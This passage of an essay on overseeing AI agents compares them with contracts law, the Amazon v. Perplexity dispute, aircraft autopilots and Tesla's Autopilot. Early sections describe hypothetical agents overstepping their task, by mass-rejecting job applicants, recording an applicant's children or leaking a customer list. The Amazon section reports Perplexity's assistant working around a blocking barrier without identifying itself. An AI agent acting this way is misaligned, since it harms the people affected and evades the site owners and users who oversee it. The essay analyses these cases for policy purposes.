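Orders are unusually easy to check, though. Each one has a stock, a price, a quantity and a direction, so a computer can compare the price with the market's and add the quantity to what the firm already holds. The limit is also set in money, which is the main thing the firm could lose. Some of an agent's actions can be counted in the same way. A limit of 20 outgoing emails an hour would have stopped the furniture maker's agent after 20 rejections, which might have been early enough for the owner to notice. But a single email that sends the customer list to a competitor is well within that limit, and emails have no market price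 to compare it with. An agent can also do harm through steps that each look normal, such as finding an applicant's social media page, saving a note about her children and ranking her lower. Another AI model could read and judge the agent's messages, but it can make mistakes that a comparison of two numbers can't.

### Who is bound when a program buys something?

Limits reduce the damage a program can do, but the law must still decide who is responsible for what it does within them. American law settled this for contracts in the early days of online shopping. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without an individual reviewing each step. Despite the name, it is not an agent in the way a lawyer or an estate agent is. The Act's official comments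 describe it as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no individual knew about it. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts made through electronic agents, if the program's action is legally attributable to the person being bound.

If an AI agent buys a non-refundable flight, the airline can normally hold the user to the purchase. This part of the law on automated software carries over well, because the airline can't know what the user told the agent, and few companies would sell to agents if customers could disown any purchase they disliked.

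The Act's comments also state the assumption behind the rule, that an electronic agent can work only within its preset programming. They add that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happens.

The Act is less helpful to a user whose agent buys the wrong thing. A person who mistypes an order on an automated site can sometimes escape the contract if the site gave no chance to correct the error. The Act has no equivalent protection for a person whose agent misunderstood a request. That person would have to rely on the general law of mistake or make a claim against the company behind the agent. The airline knows who is bound, but the user and that company still have to argue over who bears the loss.

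### A browser or an intruder?

Website owners, by contrast, must decide whether to let automated software in. By an old convention, a web bot identifies itself in its user-agent string, a line of text that software sends to a site. The owner, in turn, posts a file called robots.txt that lists what bots should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. The convention also assumes that bots and human customers are different visitors, which doesn't hold for a shopping agent because it works inside a customer's account at the customer's request.

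Amazon and the AI startup Perplexity have been fighting over such an agent since 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and return instructions on where to go next, but only the browser exchanges data with Amazon.

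Amazon's lawyers describe the assistant as an intruder. In October 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) accused Perplexity of using it to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's sites. Amazon sued in November, arguing in a complaint quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) that trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string that would reveal the assistant. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint also alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

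The trespass language reflects an argument about oversight. MLex (2026) reports that Amazon later told the appeals court that website owners are entitled to guard against the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of agents, and are best positioned to do so. On this view, a site's owner is one of an agent's overseers and must be able to refuse it access.

Perplexity compares the assistant to the user's own browser. It argues, according to Search Engine Journal's summary, that a user's agent inherits the user's permissions. If a customer may look through her past orders in Chrome, she may ask Comet to do it. In its appeal brief, described in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), Perplexity warned that Amazon's reading would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their users had chosen. Perplexity also suspected a commercial motive, since agents have no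 "eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

Both comparisons leave something out. Perplexity's comparison to a browser gives the most weight to who requested the task, but an ordinary browser doesn't choose which of forty kettles to click on. Comet's assistant does, with instructions from a company's servers. Amazon's comparison to a bot gives the most weight to who controls the software, but ordinary bots don't usually have a customer's login and shopping list.

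A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the assistant out of the store. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold a week later. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy" and suggested that perhaps the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers (Brittain, *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*).

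On 4 August the three judges rejected that picture and lifted the injunction. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court said the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the tool's help, and that Perplexity does not enter Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

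*Facebook v. Power Ventures* seemed to count against Perplexity, because the same court had held an outside platform liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. But that decision mostly concerned authorisation, and it assumed without much analysis that the platform itself gained access. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using the assistant, and they resolved any ambiguity in the law against liability. They found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), they reasoned that customers who had a worse shopping experience would blame the assistant they had chosen.

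Calling the assistant a tool fits the electronic-transactions law, but the ruling establishes little about overseeing agents. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of compensation for harm. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that an agent with more autonomy, or more direct contact with a site's servers, could still break the hacking law. The same errand might therefore have a different legal result if Perplexity ran the browser in its own data centre, even though the user would supervise it just as closely.

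If the user is the one who enters, Amazon might also now be able to bring claims against its own customers, a possibility the law professor Eric Goldman raises in comments on McCarthy's post. A footnote in the ruling preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon has taken that route. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September to revisit its decision. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

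Contract law could well serve Amazon better than the hacking law. Ropes & Gray notes that the data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn under that law, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. The August ruling in Amazon v. Perplexity settled only the temporary order, and the case has now returned to the district court.

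Amazon has begun blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Constantin quotes an Amazon spokesperson who compared such agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This comparison fits better than the one to a lockpick because it treats the company behind the agent as a business with its own duties to both the customer and the shop. Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself. An agent that did so would be easier to oversee, for the same reason that a program should have its own service account. A shop could, for instance, ask for an extra confirmation before an expensive order. But it could just as easily shut out a competitor's agent, so a duty to identify agents would work better with some limit on such blocking.

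### If the agent were an employee

Many companies now offer AI agents as personal assistants and virtual coworkers, which invites a comparison with people instead of software. The law has long governed people who act for others, such as brokers and employees. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on that law and on the economics of principal-agent problems, which arise when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to do something. The agent usually knows more than the principal about the situation and has some freedom in how to do the job. The agent may also put other interests first or hand the work to someone else.

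Kolt gives the example of instructing an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should report back or whether it may bring in other agents. Comparing the agent to a human trader works well for finding problems. The trader would face the same gaps, but would probably know without being told that fake reviews were off limits.

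Kolt is much less confident about the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement. He argues that these might not work for AI agents, whose decisions people can't interpret and which operate at unprecedented speed and scale. In the furniture firm example, a clerk who handled the applications would want to keep the job and perhaps earn a bonus, but the owner can't motivate a program that way. The owner could have read a clerk's first few rejection letters before the rest went out, but the agent worked too fast for that. And no one could dismiss or fine the agent if it broke the law. Kolt concludes that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, including better visibility into what they do and rules on liability.

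Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, starts from the opposite view. He thinks many scholars exaggerate how disruptive AI is, which he calls technological exceptionalism. He argues that AI largely resembles traditional products, so tort law would need targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. Critics often object that nobody can prove what an opaque AI system caused. Herbosch replies that courts already deal with this problem in medical malpractice cases, where it can be uncertain whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment. A rejected job applicant likewise can't prove that she would have been chosen over 139 others.

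Another refinement Herbosch proposes is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The law on defective products distinguishes manufacturing defects, which make a unit differ from its design, from design defects, which affect every unit. AI doesn't fit this distinction neatly. His proposal could help victims considerably, since American courts generally hold makers liable for manufacturing defects without proof of carelessness.

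Herbosch also separates people who choose to rely on AI, such as the driver of an autonomous car, from those who never had a choice, such as a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved. The furniture maker is like the driver, and the applicant is like the patient. This difference is easy to miss when the agent is compared to an employee. But Herbosch confines his argument to AI that performs "specific, targeted tasks", and an office agent that can switch from invoices to hiring after a one-sentence instruction fits that description poorly.

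The two arguments conflict less than their starting points suggest, because Kolt mainly asks how to make an agent behave, and Herbosch asks who should pay when it doesn't. Damages can't deter a program, but they can give the company that sells it a reason to limit outgoing messages. Herbosch is therefore persuasive that ordinary liability law can address much of the problem, at least where the victim can identify a company to sue. Kolt's concern about monitoring remains, because a company can fix only the failures it can trace. In the rejected applicant's case, tracing the failure may depend on whether the agent had its own account and a record of what it read before it ranked her.

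## What did aircraft autopilot rules assume about the pilot, and were they right?

An autopilot, unlike a payroll program or a trading algorithm, has a trained pilot supervising it for the whole flight, who can switch it off with a thumb and remains responsible for what the aircraft does. A company that tells users of an AI agent to watch it and step in is borrowing this arrangement.

An autopilot has a narrow job, and the pilots decide where to go and whether to fly around a storm. Lawrence Sperry's autopilot first flew successfully in 1913, according to *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), a history of accountability in automated aviation. It used a gyroscope to sense the aircraft's position and an electric motor to move the cables attached to the control surfaces. Modern systems can also hold a speed, follow a programmed route and land. In its guidance for manufacturers,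 *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still describes their main purpose as assisting the crew.

### Equipment in the hands of a pilot

In 1947 an American military aircraft crossed the Atlantic by following instructions on punched cards, while most of its crew read books and played cards. That July, an army fighter on autopilot hit a small private plane over Wauseon, Ohio, killing Walter Hyde, 23, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle, 18.

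Their families sued the government in a federal district court in Ohio (*Brouse v. United States*, 1949). The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction at 15-second intervals. He had not seen the other plane, and learned of the collision only after returning to base. The judge found that he had failed to keep a proper lookout, and called that duty "unavoidable" for anyone in charge of a plane "under robot control". The government had to pay a total of about $20,000. The judge didn't consider whether flying on autopilot had made it harder to keep looking.

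US aviation law gives every flight a pilot in command. *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), makes this person "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the flight rules in the same part of the regulations as far as the emergency requires. The pilot therefore has authority to match the responsibility, at least on paper. In airline flying, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also makes the airline responsible for operational control, so the pilot is not solely responsible.

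Elish and Hwang show how easily courts fitted autopilots into this scheme. In one case, a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind an airliner, and the court faulted the pilot for not switching on the autopilot. In another, the plaintiffs argued that a crew had accidentally turned off the autopilot because a switch had no guard, but the manufacturer won because its manual warned about the switch. Manufacturers sometimes lost. An appeals court upheld a verdict against the aircraft manufacturer Piper after evidence showed that the autopilot had malfunctioned just when it needed to disengage. But such evidence rarely survives a crash, and aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs now hardly ever win against autopilot manufacturers.

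### What a manufacturer may expect of the pilot

A pilot who is responsible for the flight must be able to take control back from the autopilot. The certification rule for large aircraft, the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, requires each pilot to have a button on the control wheel that disconnects the autopilot. When the autopilot disconnects, by itself or on command, both pilots must get a visible and audible warning distinct from every other warning in the cockpit. The display must show what the system is currently doing, and the position of a switch doesn't count. Even in unusual conditions, handling the disturbance when the autopilot disconnects must not require "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength".

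In its guidance, the FAA also says the crew should get an alert if conditions that could make the handover rough are building up, which it calls "Bark before Bite". For example, if an autopilot is holding a badly balanced aircraft level, the aircraft may lurch when the autopilot stops.

The rule forbids an autopilot from endangering the aircraft, even when it malfunctions, but "assumes that the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time". Under 2011 FAA guidance for smaller aircraft, a pilot who recognises a malfunction has three seconds to react while climbing, cruising or descending, and one second while manoeuvring or approaching a runway. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported either figure. Both periods start when the pilot recognises the problem, so they don't account for how long recognition takes or whether the pilot will then do the right thing.

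### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why those omissions matter. She wrote mainly about control rooms in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" begins with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator gets the tasks the designer can't work out how to automate, which are usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

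Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without use. An experienced operator adjusts a plant's output smoothly in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching a machine do the job, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Yet when an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on operators who had learned by running plants by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire those skills.

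The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from a machine doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person can't attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. The problem is deeper if the computer was installed because it decides better or faster than a person, since the operator can't check each decision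 as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training. She suggests that operators take manual control for a period in every shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. But simulators can't prepare operators for specific faults that nobody has anticipated, so operators also need general problem-solving strategies.

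Her paper argues from other people's findings. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested part of her argument in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants flew a simplified flight simulation by hand and managed its fuel, while an automatic routine checked for engine faults and they had to catch any it missed. For one group the routine's reliability stayed constant, and for the other it switched between higher and lower every ten minutes. The first group caught 33% of the faults the routine missed, and the second caught 82%.

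When monitoring the engines was their only task, participants did well with either version of the routine. This suggests that people stop checking when a system behaves consistently and they have something else to do, and both conditions apply to most users of an AI agent. The result also qualifies Bainbridge's pessimism about people's ability to monitor automation, although the sessions lasted only half an hour and faults were frequent. Even the best version of the routine missed one fault in eight, far more than any airline would accept from an autopilot.

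### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots in charge at about 35,000 feet. At 2:10:05 a.m., the speed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and one copilot immediately said, "I have the controls." He began to act in reasonable time, as the certification rule assumes a pilot will.

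But he pulled the nose up and kept pulling. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

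The BEA found that the copilots never understood that the aircraft had stalled. They had noticed the loss of speed readings but did not connect it with the procedure for that problem. The aircraft's fault display did not show that the speeds were unreliable. It showed a series of consequences, which one copilot read aloud while the other struggled with the controls. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. Later, the stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed was too low for the computer to treat its data as valid, and started again when the copilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. At least twice, he reacted by pulling the nose up again, which silenced the warning.

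The two copilots had about 2,900 and 6,500 flying hours and the captain had nearly 11,000, but they lacked practice at this task. Autopilots normally fly at that height, and the copilots had done their stall exercises at low altitude, where they knew what was coming. Both had practised with unreliable speed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the flood of messages. The BEA observed that the industry's safety model assumed pilots would remember how to recognise and escape a stall, although they almost never met one. Bainbridge had predicted something close to this 26 years earlier.

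The BEA studied earlier flights whose crews had lost their speed readings in cruise. Those crews too had tended to dismiss the stall warning, and none had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed, but they had stayed close to their flight path. The A330 would have nearly held its height without large control movements, so a crew could survive by doing little. Airbus, Air France and the authorities had treated the risk as under control because a procedure existed and no crew had strayed far. The handovers had gone well enough to hide that crews were not following the procedure.

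### The Boeing 737 MAX

The trouble with the 737 MAX began with Boeing's assumptions about pilots. The system responsible, MCAS, was separate from the autopilot and worked only when the autopilot was off. Boeing had fitted larger engines to the 737, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS countered this by adjusting the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when a single sensor showed the aircraft at too steep an angle to the airflow. If the pilots reversed the adjustment and the sensor still showed too steep an angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

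A faulty sensor reading activated the Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how the aircraft had passed certification.

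When Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal control movements and without exceptional skill. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and would follow a procedure from memory. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing relied on them to class the hazard as "major". That class ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" and brings less demanding safety requirements.

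Boeing also had pilots try the failure in a simulator. The engineers reproduced the tail movement MCAS would cause, but not the faulty sensor that would trigger it. On the real flights, that sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had to work out which of several problems came first, while the pilots in the simulator had only one clear problem to solve.

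On Lion Air 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew fully reversed every push except the last few. The Ethiopian crew used the switches that cut power to the tail adjustment, but by then the aircraft was badly out of balance, and the recorded data suggest that the power later came back on. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They noticed the pattern after MCAS had pushed the nose down several times, used the switches and flew on by hand to their destination. Even this crew reacted more slowly than Boeing had assumed.

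The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as expected. It wanted makers of other large passenger aircraft to do the same, and the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the recommended reassessments. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its certification rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then to require such systems.

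The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show a steep angle, and can't push the nose down further than a pilot can correct by pulling on the column. Pilots also have to train for an MCAS failure in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of the assumptions about pilot response on which manufacturers and the FAA relied. The repair to the MAX is the most useful precedent for agents because much of it reduced what the pilot had to do, whereas keeping the old software and training pilots to be faster would still have relied on them to respond in time.

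### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can absorb blame and so protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She calls someone a moral crumple zone when they are held responsible for an accident despite having had limited control over what the system did. An earlier paper by Elish and Hwang used the phrase "liability sponge". As an example of how the press assigns blame, that paper describes a CNN story that led with the Air France pilots' mistakes and mentioned the known fault in the speed probes only in its second half.

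Elish's idea fits some cases better than others. The fighter pilot over Ohio seems a poor example, because he could have kept a better lookout and the government paid the damages. The Air France copilots had working controls, and a correct movement in the first minute would probably have saved the aircraft. Their control was limited mainly because they didn't understand what was happening, and the cockpit contributed a good deal to their confusion. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews come closest to Elish's description, since a system kept undoing their corrections.

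Accident investigators also resist the pattern more than courts or newspapers do. The BEA does not apportion blame, and it addressed its 41 recommendations to regulators and other authorities. The NTSB concentrated on Boeing's assumptions. Elish's concept is therefore a better warning about liability law and public opinion than about aviation safety work. AI agents have no equivalent of the BEA, so blame for their accidents is more likely to stay with whoever the law or a contract first assigns it to. Terms of service that require users to check everything an agent does would assign it to the user.

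### Safe flying, and what made it possible

The accidents have to be weighed against the overall safety record. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Cockpits became much more automated over the same period, and a pilot in command remained responsible throughout. Keeping a pilot responsible for an automated cockpit can therefore hardly be as hopeless as Bainbridge's argument can make it sound.

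The figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the pilot's role, since engines, weather forecasting and incident reporting also improved. But accident counts leave out flights that a pilot rescued. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight saved theirs, and the crews who lost their speed readings before Air France 447 at least kept their aircraft under control. A fair reading is that the pilot is a useful backup who sometimes fails, and that the industry spent heavily on making the backup work.

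The user of an AI agent probably doesn't have the same support. An airline pilot has a licence for the type of aircraft and returns to the simulator regularly. The furniture maker in the earlier example, who supervised an agent that rejected 130 job applicants in a morning, had a subscription but no comparable training. The pilot also has a colleague whose job includes noticing mistakes. Two pilots can be confused together, as they were on Air France 447, but a small firm often has nobody else to notice mistakes.

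Alerts are a harder problem, and money alone may not solve it. The Airbus detected that its speed readings disagreed, so it disconnected the autopilot and sounded a warning. An agent that misreads an owner's wishes usually has no second interpretation to compare with the first, so it carries on and the owner gets no warning to take over. The rule that a handover must be loud and distinct is worth copying, but it helps only with failures that the software can detect, such as a rejected payment or a missing file.

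The equipment and tasks also differ. A regulator has to accept evidence of how an airliner's autopilot fails before the plane carries passengers, but no comparable check covers a general office agent. Such a check would be difficult to design because the owner can give an agent a new kind of task in a sentence, whereas an autopilot holds a height or a course that the crew can read off an instrument. Some users are much better placed to judge an agent's work. A programmer who asks an agent to change code can read the change, test it and ask a colleague to review it. The comparison with a pilot is reasonable for such a person, at least while the programmer still writes enough code to stay in practice.

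Elish has argued in MIT Technology Review that regulators of self-driving cars should ask whether the role they give a safety driver is reasonable. Asking the same about agents separates two duties that aviation law combines in the pilot's job, deciding to use automation and catching its errors. The furniture maker can fairly be held responsible for deciding to use an agent for hiring. But it would repeat Boeing's mistake to expect the same person to spot a bad ranking in time with no training and no alarm.

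The agent's user does have more time than a pilot. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and gave an aircraft in flight as a case where it isn't. Many office tasks, such as sending rejection letters, can wait for a proper review by the user, who doesn't have to react within three seconds.

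## What did driver assistance teach about sharing control, and do its levels fit agents?

Someone who uses an AI agent at work is more like a motorist supervising a car that steers itself than like an airline pilot, because the motorist usually has an ordinary driving licence and may never have read the manual. The car industry also has a numbered scale of automation, which several groups have adapted for agents.

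### Six levels, and the line between 2 and 3

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the scale in a standard called J3016. Each level describes what the car does and what the person still has to do.

| Level | The car | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest of the driving |
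| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road constantly and corrects mistakes at once |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions, and asks for help when it can't continue | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions, and brings itself to a safe stop if necessary | Rides as a passenger in those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Rides as a passenger |

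*Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) groups levels 1 and 2 as assisted driving and levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. Cars at levels 2 and 3 can look identical to a passenger, since both steer, brake and keep their distance, but at level 2 the driver must watch the road. If a level 2 car fails to detect a parked lorry, only the driver can prevent the crash. At level 3 the driver may answer email, because the car monitors the road and must request that the driver take over in good time. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, generally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after such a request before starting its own emergency stop.

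Level 2 therefore depends on a person to keep checking a system that usually works, which Bainbridge thought people do badly. Level 3 depends on the car detecting when it is approaching a situation it can't handle.

### Autopilot's crash record

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front. Tesla classes it as level 2. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened investigation EA22-002 in June 2022 to find out whether Autopilot undermined the driver supervision that level 2 requires.

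According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and excluded 489, for reasons such as insufficient data or the other driver being at fault. The remaining 467 included 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In the other 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

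These counts can't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall unless they are compared with the distance driven and with similar cars on similar roads. They are better evidence about supervision. The 211 frontal collisions are the kind of failure to expect when someone stops watching. In the 111 accidental switch-offs, the driver may not have noticed that the car had handed back control. Aviation rules try to prevent unnoticed handovers with an alarm unlike any other in the cockpit.

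NHTSA put much of the blame on a mismatch between how much drivers trusted Autopilot and how weakly it checked their attention. Autopilot was easy to switch on and did a lot of the driving, which gave drivers more confidence than other makers' systems did. This mismatch created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot, conceding that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with better warnings and measures to reduce confusion about which mode the car was in. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026), a completion rate that few recalls of physical parts reach.

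NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same kinds in updated cars and mentions concerns from the agency's own first tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. The inquiry appears to be still open. A company that sells AI agents can send a safeguard to every customer just as quickly, but if users can switch it off, it will mainly protect those careful enough to leave it on.

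NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, which requires supervision too. In crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, glare, dust or similar conditions had impaired the cameras, and the system either did not detect the problem or alerted the driver only just before impact. A driver who relies on alerts to know when to take over gets no warning if the system doesn't detect that its cameras are impaired.

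### Tesla's defence

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and also sued Tesla. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami placed 33% of the blame on the company. Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. It had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

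Tesla argued that a reckless driver caused the crash and that the car had no defect. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of the speed, and he knew he was supposed to watch the road. According to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*, the company argued that the verdict "defies common sense" and that a carmaker can't be held responsible for drivers like him. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal reported. Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups urged the court to throw the verdict out, partly because it would require carmakers to fit features that are not standard in the industry.

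Some crashes fit Tesla's account. After a Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. An attention monitor can do little to prevent that. But the defence is weaker where the design predictably leads to misuse, as NHTSA found in many of the crashes it studied. The Miami jury still assigned McGee most of the blame, but it did not make him a moral crumple zone by assigning him all of it.

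One verdict under appeal is a weak precedent, and others may be slow to arrive. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Tesla settled a case about a collision with a fire truck just before a jury could consider it.

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's website had also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative judge found that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of exploiting ambiguity and that "Full Self-Driving Capability" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", as quoted by Electrek.

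The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains that the department adopted the findings in December 2025 but dropped the manufacturing suspension. It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or face a one-month suspension of its sales licence. Tesla stopped using the name in California and kept its licence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026).

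Tesla disputed the findings and asked a Los Angeles court in February to cancel the order (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026). There is no sign of a ruling yet. In October the company won a related dispute when a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue as a class over its self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The appeals court's decision was about whether customers could sue together, so it does not settle whether the claims were true.

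The dispute over the name matters for agents because a product's name can lead people to ignore a rule about using it. Tesla told regulators that Autopilot was level 2 and told drivers to keep watching, but few drivers have read J3016, and the name on the website suggested that the car needed less supervision. A company creates a similar conflict when it advertises an "AI employee" but its terms of service require the customer to check every action.

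### Britain asks whether anyone needs to watch

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). Nobody inside a Cybercab can brake, so Tesla cannot use its defence from the Benavides case.

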